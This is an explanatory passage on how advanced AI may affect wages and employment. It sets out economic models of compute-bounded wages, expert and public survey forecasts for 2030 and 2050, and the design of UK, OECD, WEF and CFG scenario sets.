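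### Pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing. He separates *bottleneck* work (such as producing food and energy), which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work (such as hospitality or the arts), which does not. As computing becomes abundant, AI takes part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

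People still earn a wage because they save computing that could be used elsewhere:

wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

If an hour on a chip costs $2 and AI needs 100 of those hours to do what a surgeon does in one, the surgeon can earn $200 an hour. If AI became ten times as efficient at surgery alone, the surgeon's pay would drop to $20. But if it became ten times as efficient at everything, each hour on a chip would produce ten times as much and be worth about $20, so the surgeon would still earn $200. In this model, pay depends on how hard a person's work is for AI compared with other work. Supplementary work pays less than it would cost to replace the worker with AI, since otherwise AI would do it.

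If AI could do everything people can, wages would stop growing with the economy. If replacing each of the world's 3.6 billion workers took 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the brain's estimated speed, replacing them all would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations a second. If computers supplied that much, labour's share of income would be at most 50 per cent. If they supplied 10²⁷, it would be at most 0.4 per cent, although each worker would earn as much as in the first case.

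Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before AI. Any group of them could stop trading with the AI economy and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much. Restrepo assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, and acknowledges that the argument fails if the group also needs land or energy that the AI economy is bidding for.

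The comparison is also with an economy that has no computing at all. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated and that moving from there to full automation might leave workers worse off. In the table of wages above, for example, the wage at 91 per cent automation is no lower than the wage with no automation, but it is less than a quarter of the peak wage between those two points.

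They also doubt that computing will keep growing as fast as Restrepo assumes, because chips are improving more slowly than they used to. The cost of computing matters as much as the amount. They point to the computer-vision study that Acemoglu used, which did not cover general models. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. In Restrepo's model, wages change gradually if computing is the main constraint. If computing is plentiful and AI's abilities are the constraint, a group of workers' wages drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

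### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, makes a more hopeful argument based on scarce computing in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; reposted with clarifications in 2026). Suppose a given amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, it makes sense to use it for that and leave the patient to the human, for a total of $2,200. Economists call this *comparative advantage*: who should do a job depends on what else each could be doing, even if one of them is better at it.

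The argument depends on computing staying scarce relative to its valuable uses. If the engineering work in the example were worth less than $800 and the doctor had nothing else useful to do, the AI would take over the appointment. Smith replies that this won't happen because a richer society will always find more valuable uses for AI, so the price of computing will keep rising and human pay with it. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing instead settles at a constant level as computing accumulates, and the economy can't leave essential work to a fixed number of people while everything else grows. Smith's conclusion is therefore more likely to hold if something permanently limits the supply of computing than if computing just takes time to build.

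Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much people earn. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes, people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Smith discusses horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but were replaced by cars and lorries because the land and human care they needed had better uses. People don't need computing to live, but, like data centres, they do need land and energy. Smith therefore wants some limit on data centres' use of both.

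Barnett bases a forecast on the same fear. If land is fixed and takes 10 per cent of income, and labour (human and artificial) and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half under a standard production formula. If labour and capital grow a millionfold, wages fall to a quarter of their original level. Better technology could easily outweigh losses of that size, and Trammell thinks natural resources matter too little today for this effect to be strong. Barnett replies that innovation must eventually run into physical limits while the number of AI workers keeps growing. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

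Low wages would not necessarily make people poor, because they could live on investments or public payments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to be much better off even as wages collapse. The three run a company that aims to automate all work, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. People who own no investments would depend on how governments shared out the gains.

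### Work that people want other people to do

Some jobs might also be left to people because nobody wants machines to do them. Korinek and Suh call these *nostalgic jobs* and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would last. An AI therapist might know a patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour, and few parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh see a similar risk for judges, since people may find it hard to defend using human judges if AI proves much fairer.

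Sport is a better candidate. Thompson and colleagues argue that spectators pay partly to see human struggle and achievement, so a machine that runs faster is no substitute. People may also want a human judge who is answerable for the verdict, or a human carer for the company. How much of the work remains for people depends on whether customers value the person or only the result. For example, a patient who wants a carer's company may still be happy for a robot to do the lifting.

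Wages would then depend on how much people spend on work that only humans could do. Today, workers receive about 60 of every 100 dollars of US income. Suppose the economy grew tenfold, so that those 100 dollars became 1,000, and people spent 10 per cent of their income on such work while machines did everything else. Workers would receive 100 dollars, more than the 60 they get now, although their share of income had fallen to 10 per cent. If people spent 3 per cent, workers would receive 30 dollars, half of what they get today. Current spending is a poor guide to which share is more likely, because customers have rarely had to choose between a person and a machine that does the job equally well.

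## What do experts expect, and what do they disagree about?

Economic models can estimate wages and jobs from an assumption about AI, but someone has to choose the assumption. Surveys show what informed people would choose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues conducted the most detailed survey, collecting forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average.

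Only about 3 per cent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who did were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to responses from the kinds of economist who were underrepresented.

### Three versions of 2030

Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030, regardless of how widely it is used. AI counts as having a capability only if it does the work as reliably as professionals and at no greater cost.

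- **Slow.** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and replace nearly all of a customer service team. Robots can wash up in any US home as fast as most people.
- **Rapid.** No freelance software engineer can outperform AI. It can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and run the company that publishes it. Robots can work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing while they do the dishes.

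On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. The table shows the median answers on rapid progress and the economy it would produce. It groups company staff and policy researchers together as AI experts.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth, 2045–49: overall forecast | Growth if progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2050: overall forecast | Participation if progress is rapid |
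|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists expect AI to advance a good deal but the economy to grow about as fast as it does now. Even with rapid AI progress, growth would be slower than the 4.1 per cent a year the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Still, by 2050 the economy would be 25 per cent larger with rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast.

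*Labour force participation* is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62 per cent in February 2026, so a rate of 55 per cent would be a fall of 7 points. Some of that fall would happen without AI as the population ages. To estimate AI's share, Karger and colleagues looked at the slow scenario, in which economists expect 59.2 per cent in 2050, a fall of 2.8 points. They attribute the other 4.2 points to AI. That is 60 per cent of the fall, though they describe it as roughly half in their summary. Among 270 million adults, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

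The economists' median of 55 per cent is uncertain. Without the extra weights, it would have been 58 per cent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges, the middle 80 per cent of outcomes ran from about 45 to 65 per cent.

Economists expect unemployment of 6 per cent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, half the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because people who give up looking for work count as outside the labour force, not as unemployed.

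### Why such capable AI adds only a point of growth

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario assumes less capability, since its robots do not improve, but it produces far more growth. Their GDP figures imply average growth of 2.3 per cent a year from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 in the modest scenario, 3.7 in the substantial one and 7.9 in the extreme one. The economists' median forecast for the same five years is 3.3 per cent a year with rapid progress.

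The dates explain some of this. The growth question ends at the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year, so most of the benefit would come after the forecast period. But the economists' growth forecast for 2045–49 is still only 3.5 per cent, and by then companies would have had 15 years to adopt the technology.

In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The economists also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Still, if progress is rapid, they expect people to use generative AI for 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has AI in use for 30 per cent of work in 2030. The measures differ, but the 2030 figures are close enough to suggest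 that the bigger difference is over how much output rises when people use AI.

Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents' answers stayed too close to past growth, because the online form displayed it prominently beside each question.

The economists also disagree with Korinek and colleagues about which jobs would shrink. If progress is rapid, the economists expect manufacturing, construction and mining to fall from 13 per cent of the labour force to 8 per cent by 2050, while finance, information and business services stay at about 20 per cent. In Korinek and colleagues' model, builders and other manual workers gain most, because AI never does their work. Much of the difference is probably because the economists' rapid scenario includes robots.

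### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Published forecasts are much further apart than the medians in this survey. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual economic growth over the next decade. The economist Tom Cunningham compared such forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, most forecasters accept the same economic reasoning but differ over how fast AI will improve.

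Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the *variance* of the economists' forecasts, a standard measure of spread. Each economist had given odds for the scenarios and a range of outcomes, both overall and for rapid progress. From these, Karger and colleagues worked out the range each economist must have had in mind for slow and moderate progress combined. The total variance then has four parts:

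1. each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario
2. disagreement between economists about the outcome within the same scenario
3. each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen
4. disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are

For growth up to 2030, the four parts make up 78.7, 16.1, 4.9 and 0.3 per cent of the spread, so most of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists. Karger and colleagues interpret part 2 as disagreement about economics and part 4 as disagreement about the pace of AI. Disagreement about economics is about fifty times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI.

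Part 4 can be written as a formula:

part 4 = variance of the economists' odds × (growth with rapid progress − growth without it)²

The economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point over those years. If one of them gives rapid progress a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 25 per cent, that disagreement makes their overall forecasts differ by just 0.2 points. If they had expected rapid progress to add 13 points, as AI does in the last year of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the same disagreement would have made their forecasts differ by 2.6 points and added 169 times as much to the variance. Disagreement about the odds has a small effect on the forecasts because these economists mostly agree that very capable AI would change growth very little.

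The two results could both be true, because Cunningham compared a different set of people, including some who expect explosive growth. Forecasters who expect 30 per cent growth may disagree with the rest about what AI will become, while academic economists disagree with each other about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme views.

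### A top category with no upper limit

Respondents had to choose the closest match, so the "rapid" scenario covers both AI that only just fits its description and AI that goes far beyond it. People who disagree about the ceiling on AI capabilities can therefore give this scenario the same odds.

Two forecasters could both give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and agree that it would raise growth to 3 per cent a year if AI only just fits the scenario's description, and to 10 per cent if AI goes far beyond human ability. If the first is 90 per cent sure that AI would stop near the description, that forecaster expects growth of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10, or 3.7 per cent, in the scenario. If the second is 90 per cent sure that AI would go far beyond it, the same calculation gives 9.3 per cent. They disagree only about how far AI will go, but Karger and colleagues' method would count the whole difference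 as economic because both forecasters give the scenario the same odds.

We can see from their detailed results how much this could matter. The table attributes all the disagreement within the rapid scenario to capability instead of economics. This certainly overstates the role of capability, because some of that disagreement must be about adoption and new jobs.

| Forecast by economists | Share of variance as Karger and colleagues divide it: economics | Capability | After moving the rapid scenario: economics | Capability |
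|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030 | 16.1% | 0.3% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Participation in 2030 | 11.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Growth, 2045–49 | 19.4% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 7.3% |
| Participation in 2050 | 39.7% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 7.6% |

Economics is still ahead in three of the four rows, though no longer by fifty to one, and it is behind in the second row.

The large figure for participation in 2050 has a further problem because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in the twenty years after. Two economists could both choose the slow scenario while one of them still expects machines to do nearly everything by 2045. Their forecasts for 2050 would then be far apart because they disagree about capability, but the method would again count the difference as disagreement about economics.

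Karger and colleagues discuss a version of this objection and think the effect is small. Respondents' written reasons mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The forecasts for 2030 also support their view, since economists who thought rapid progress more likely than the median did not expect it to bring more growth than the rest did (3.3 per cent against 3.5). But for the late 2040s they did forecast more growth (4.0 per cent against 3.3), as one would expect if they also pictured AI going further.

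The survey shows that economists who give the same odds to the same scenario forecast very different economies, but they may not have the same AI in mind.

### An argument over the scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which employs several of Karger's co-authors, asks a group of specialists similar questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. When it published the answers to an earlier version of the three-scenario question, a critic objected online that none of the scenarios described little or no progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle any well-defined task that a competent human assistant could finish in an hour. Offering this as the lowest option might lead people to treat large advances as the minimum.

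One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents were told to choose the closest match, which covers worlds slower or faster than the scenarios, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. The researcher added that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities. Some respondents had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario, which another participant in the exchange found hard to believe. If specialists cannot agree whether a description fits the AI they can already use, they will probably picture different things when they read a description of AI in 2030.

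The critic also pointed out that the panel had asked what percentage of experts would later choose each scenario. Somebody who thinks there is a 51 per cent chance of an unmistakable leap in AI could reasonably answer 51 or 100. Karger and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the experts' most common choice. But they also showed respondents the panel's average answers from June 2025, which were 29.8 per cent for slow, 47.9 for moderate and 22.3 for rapid. The economists then gave moderate progress 47.4 per cent. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the two surveys are not independent, because respondents to the second saw the results of the first.

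The panel answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey in February 2026. Its economists gave rapid AI progress a median chance of 20 per cent, twice the figure in the main survey, but still forecast economic growth of 2.5 per cent up to 2030. The panel also included 51 computer scientists, whom the main survey had left out. If progress is rapid, the computer scientists expect growth of 5.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s and labour force participation of 50 per cent in 2050, while the economists expect 4.0 per cent and 55 per cent.

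### Two questions, 69 years apart

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and published the results in 2024. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for the same probability was 2116.

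Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, so slow adoption should not explain the gap. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues were surprised by the difference and concluded that it looked like an effect of the wording. They also noted that people answering the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs. People who have just thought about one occupation may remember how many awkward parts it has.

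Some researchers may also have had a sensible reason for giving the later date. The word "task" suggests a distinct item such as reading a scan, while "occupation" suggests everything a radiologist does in a week, including the parts nobody writes down. The researchers may have been less sure about those unlisted tasks. Even so, a difference of 69 years is far too large for either date to serve as a forecast on its own. The question about tasks had produced 2060 in the survey a year earlier, so a year of news in which ChatGPT became famous moved that date by 13 years, about a fifth of the difference made by changing one word.

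The gap also matters for Karger and colleagues' work, because their scenarios mix tasks (unloading a dishwasher) with whole occupations (freelance software engineer, chief executive). A respondent may find the same level of AI more or less likely depending on which examples they focus on.

### What the public thinks AI will never do

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, and offered "never" as an answer. Of the questions in these surveys, this one is the closest to a question about the ceiling of AI capabilities. Korinek and colleagues plot the results for four of the tasks.

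| Task | AI already can | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

Few people chose a date after 2030. Of the 61 per cent who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery by then, about two-thirds said it would never happen. People who doubt that AI will do something soon seem to doubt that it ever will, so it is hard to separate their view of AI's limits from their view of how fast it will improve. Their view of its limits may also reflect how much they have used it. Nearly one in five said that AI would never write routine emails as well as a professional, although many offices were already using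 it to write them.

The median respondent expects AI to be capable of six of the eight tasks by 2030. The median forecasts are also that people will use AI for 40 per cent of the work it can do, that it will cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third, and that half of its use will be automation. The median respondent expects someone who loses a job to AI to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search. Respondents disagree widely about how useful AI is today. About 30 per cent think it saves no time even on the tasks that suit it best, while 49 per cent think it cuts the time by at least half.

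Korinek and colleagues fed these answers into their model and found that the public expects something close to the substantial scenario. That result depends on which answer they used for capability. Their conversion of the eight tasks implies that AI will be able to do 71 per cent of knowledge work in 2030. But when they asked workers what share of their own working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could, the median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 per cent.

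Knowledge work is 62 per cent of all work in the model, so the first answer means that AI could affect 44 per cent of the economy's work. The second means only 17 per cent, which is below even the modest scenario's 20 per cent. People may underrate the threat to their own jobs, as Korinek and colleagues suggest they often do with new technology. But they know their own work better than they know bookkeeping or running a website, and the eight tasks leave out the meetings, interruptions and favours that fill much of an office day.

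### Two forecasts from November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, explained a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That would meet or exceed the requirements of the rapid scenario, to which the economists had given a 14 per cent chance.

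Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Those two numbers suggest that Erdil expects AI research either to take off soon or to progress more slowly over many years. If an explosion of that kind led quickly to full automation, Erdil would be assigning 20 percentage points of probability to roughly the next two years (about 10 a year) and 30 to the eleven or so after that (fewer than 3 a year). The calculation is rough because full automation also needs robots, and an AI that beats every expert might still have to wait for people to build them.

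Patel and Erdil saw the same year of progress, including the mathematical results that did most to change Patel's mind. Patel's forecast depends on progress being as fast in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly as it has been in mathematics. Erdil has a commercial interest in early automation, but his median forecast is still ten years later than Patel's date for AI matching the best experts.

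## How are scenarios built to cover a wide range of capabilities?

Officials planning for 2030 cannot wait for forecasters such as Patel and Erdil to agree, so many check their plans against several scenarios. The results depend on which futures the scenarios cover.

The UK government's scenarios are the clearest example of how authors choose which futures to cover. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, built a first set in 2023 and then led the work on a second, *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026.

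### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the first set. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) gives the method in four steps:

1. Staff listed 27 things that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain, such as whether AI could improve itself. They grouped these into five *critical uncertainties*: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
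2. They gave each one an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of the capability axis, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests. At the high end, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and acts in the physical world.
3. They combined the outcomes. Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Staff checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts then voted to choose five that were diverse and interesting.
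4. They wrote a story for each of the five, putting back the detail that the two extremes had left out.

Checking outcomes in pairs makes the third step manageable, but a single judgment can rule out many scenarios. Any pair of outcomes appears in 8 of the 32 combinations, so if the group decided, for example, that very capable AI could not go with low use, it would remove a quarter of them.

In 2026 the team rewrote the evidence and the stories, replaced each axis's two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5, and added a sixth axis. Combining only the two ends of each axis would give 64 scenarios, but four of the five new scenarios are updates of old ones. The experts' 2023 vote therefore still largely determines which futures British officials consider.

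### Why job losses got an axis of their own

The sixth axis is labour displacement. In 2023, the effect on jobs was part of the axis for level of use. The UK government team separated the two in response to reviewers' comments, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. For example, if two firms gave AI to all their staff, and one kept everyone while the other dismissed half, both would have had the same score on the old axis.

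The team says displacement depends not only on how much AI is used but also on whether it replaces workers or complements them, whether customers or the law require a human, and whether lower prices lead people to buy more. It cites a study in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice as better.

The table shows three of the six scores for each scenario.

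| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Jobs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses mostly among junior staff, or firms simply hire less |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Large layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; most people find new work, often for much less pay |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as in the 2000s |
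| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels; only half of those replaced find new work |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment goes above recession levels while the economy grows fast |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same AI. It matches an average person at most mental tasks, can do most of what a remote worker does, and completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or more.

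In the Augmented Growth scenario, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of the work. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and new jobs appear for people who supervise AI. Workers in jobs exposed to AI earn and spend more, which creates work in hospitality and construction.

In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and an AI worker costs far less than a person. Firms that automate put pressure on those that don't, and entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. People who lose their jobs spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought to Britain, and much of the profit goes abroad.

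This is a much gloomier view of growth than Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The British story usefully includes this fall in spending, which their model leaves out, but gives no figures for its size. Even "recession-era" unemployment is vague, since the British rate peaked at 11.9 per cent in 1984 but only 8.5 per cent in 2011.

In this scenario, AI becomes able to do most remote work only in 2029, yet it has displaced large numbers of office workers by 2030. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026. The team calls the scenario's pace of adoption unprecedented, and it designed the scenarios to stretch officials' assumptions.

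Open Frontier has less capable AI than Augmented Growth but a higher displacement score, because firms can cheaply adapt *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, and use them to replace staff. A planner who looked only at capability would wrongly expect more displacement in Augmented Growth.

None of the five scenarios describes a future in which AI is very capable but few firms use it much. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The UK government team acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be used more, and that law, habit or limited access could prevent this. The gap matters because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected slow adoption to hold back growth even if AI progress is rapid, and a department could test its plans against all five scenarios without considering that possibility.

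### How low should the range go?

A score of 1 on the British capability scale represents the least progress the team considered plausible by 2030. Even then, AI would be substantially better than in 2026. It would write nearly all code, match a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks, and complete technical work that takes an experienced person days.

The last of these may be close. In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours, which is more than three working days, though its tasks are more clearly defined than most real work. By this measure, AI is already near the bottom of a range meant for 2030.

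The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British set has close equivalents of the last three but no stall. In the stall scenario, the best AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as the best AI of 2025. The paper compares this with passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag made higher speeds impractical.

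For the stall scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that AI would level off at twice the task length it could manage in 2025, which for software meant four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in November 2025, three months before the paper came out, with a time horizon of about five hours. AI could still stall, but at a much higher level. The low end of a range tends to go out of date first, because one new model can rule it out, while nobody can rule out the high end until the forecast date arrives.

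The accelerating scenario has the opposite problem. Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling of task length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, *n* doublings take

70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total time never exceeds 70 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinitely long tasks in less than six years. Starting from two hours in mid-2025, it gives about 730,000 hours by mid-2030, or more than 350 years of full-time work. A steady doubling time of seven months would give about 760 hours by then, or four and a half months of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues sensibly report the accelerating result only as "more than a month".

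The UK government report says AI is unlikely to prove a definite disappointment, because even if progress slowed, companies would find new ways to build existing AI into products. This is a good reason to expect further effects on jobs but a weaker reason to rule out a stall in capability, because much of what the report describes is adoption. In the first row of the earlier example of 100 hours of work, machines could take over up to 24 more hours without AI improving. Hobbs and colleagues likewise assume that people keep finding uses for AI during a stall.

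Users can narrow the range further. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It argued that the question for health care was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This simplifies the exercise but drops both scenarios in which progress slows.

### Other choices of axes

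The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its scenarios by varying whether AI advances exponentially or incrementally and whether workers' readiness for it is widespread or limited.

| | Workers widely ready | Few workers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | **Supercharged Progress:** many occupations disappear, but new ones grow quickly | **The Age of Displacement:** technology does more than half of all tasks and unemployment soars |
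| Incremental AI progress | **Co-Pilot Economy:** AI mostly helps people do their existing work | **Stalled Progress:** AI replaces routine work, and many displaced workers move to less productive jobs |

In the Stalled Progress scenario, despite its name, AI keeps improving steadily while productivity and living standards disappoint. So none of the scenarios in this set has AI capabilities levelling off either.

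For a given rate of AI progress, workers' skills determine whether the outcome is good or bad. This suits an audience of employers, who can pay for training, but it probably overstates what training can do. Even in Supercharged Progress, where most workers are ready, wages plummet across most sectors. The World Economic Forum also notes that there is no standard global measure of AI skills, so it would be hard to tell whether the world was in a high-skill or low-skill scenario. It measures AI capability by the average score of the five best models on a test of questions about images and text. That average was already 84.2 out of 100, so exponential progress would hardly show up.

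The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. Staff filtered and grouped these combinations, then rewrote them with help from outside experts.

CFG's longer list included job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment. The team removed it as "downstream", meaning that it follows largely from how independently AI can work. That is a poor assumption for a study of jobs, since equally capable AI leaves unemployment stable in one of the British scenarios and raises it to recession levels in another. It is more reasonable for CFG, whose main concerns are security and who controls AI.

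CFG's *The future of AI* groups outcomes by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether a single developer dominates, and presents five scenarios with two endings each. In the Plateau scenario, AI runs out of good training data and reaches a hard ceiling, though in one ending a huge training run in 2027 succeeds and progress resumes. The text, finished in April 2025, dates the plateau to late 2026. The mathematical proofs of that November make this date look wrong, but a later plateau is still possible.

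The three sets of scenarios are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who led the OECD paper, also advised on the British scenarios and contributed to CFG's. Their agreement that progress could slow, continue or take off is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same view.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

The UK government team treated the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its report. Hobbs and colleagues thought AI's path was too uncertain to assign likelihoods. CFG considered assigning them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each scenario seriously, regardless of its odds.

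There are good reasons not to attach probabilities to scenarios. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong in some respect. If each of the six axes in the British scenarios had an even chance of turning out as a scenario describes, independently of the others, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent. Readers might dismiss a scenario given that probability, although a future close to it could be quite likely. The British scenarios also overlap, and the team expects the real future to mix elements of several, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent.

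Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also argue from defence planning in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They ask whether it could happen, how much harm it would do and whether anyone is ready for it.

But "plausible" can mean a chance of 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, whose expectations for 2030 fell within the slowing and continuing scenarios, although some also found a stall or superintelligence plausible. If all four scenarios are presented as equally plausible, readers could miss the difference between what the specialists expected and what some of them only found plausible.

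The share of scenarios that include an outcome is not an estimate of its probability, though readers may also take it as one. Two of the five British scenarios have unemployment at recession levels or worse, which a minister could mistake for a 40 per cent chance. The experts chose the 2023 scenarios partly for variety, and the Government Office for Science deliberately included none that was largely benign. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because misuse seemed more useful for policymakers to think about, not because those futures were unlikely.

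Vivid stories can distort judgment. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated, on average, a 0.14 per cent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated a 0.47 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second estimate was over three times as high, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

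Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions, found a similar effect with full scenario exercises. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists worked through possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede. As they imagined each future in more detail, they judged more and more of them likely, until their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent, although advocates of scenarios had hoped the exercises would cure overconfidence. Open-minded experts, who drew on many different ideas, were more susceptible to this effect than those who explained everything with one big theory.

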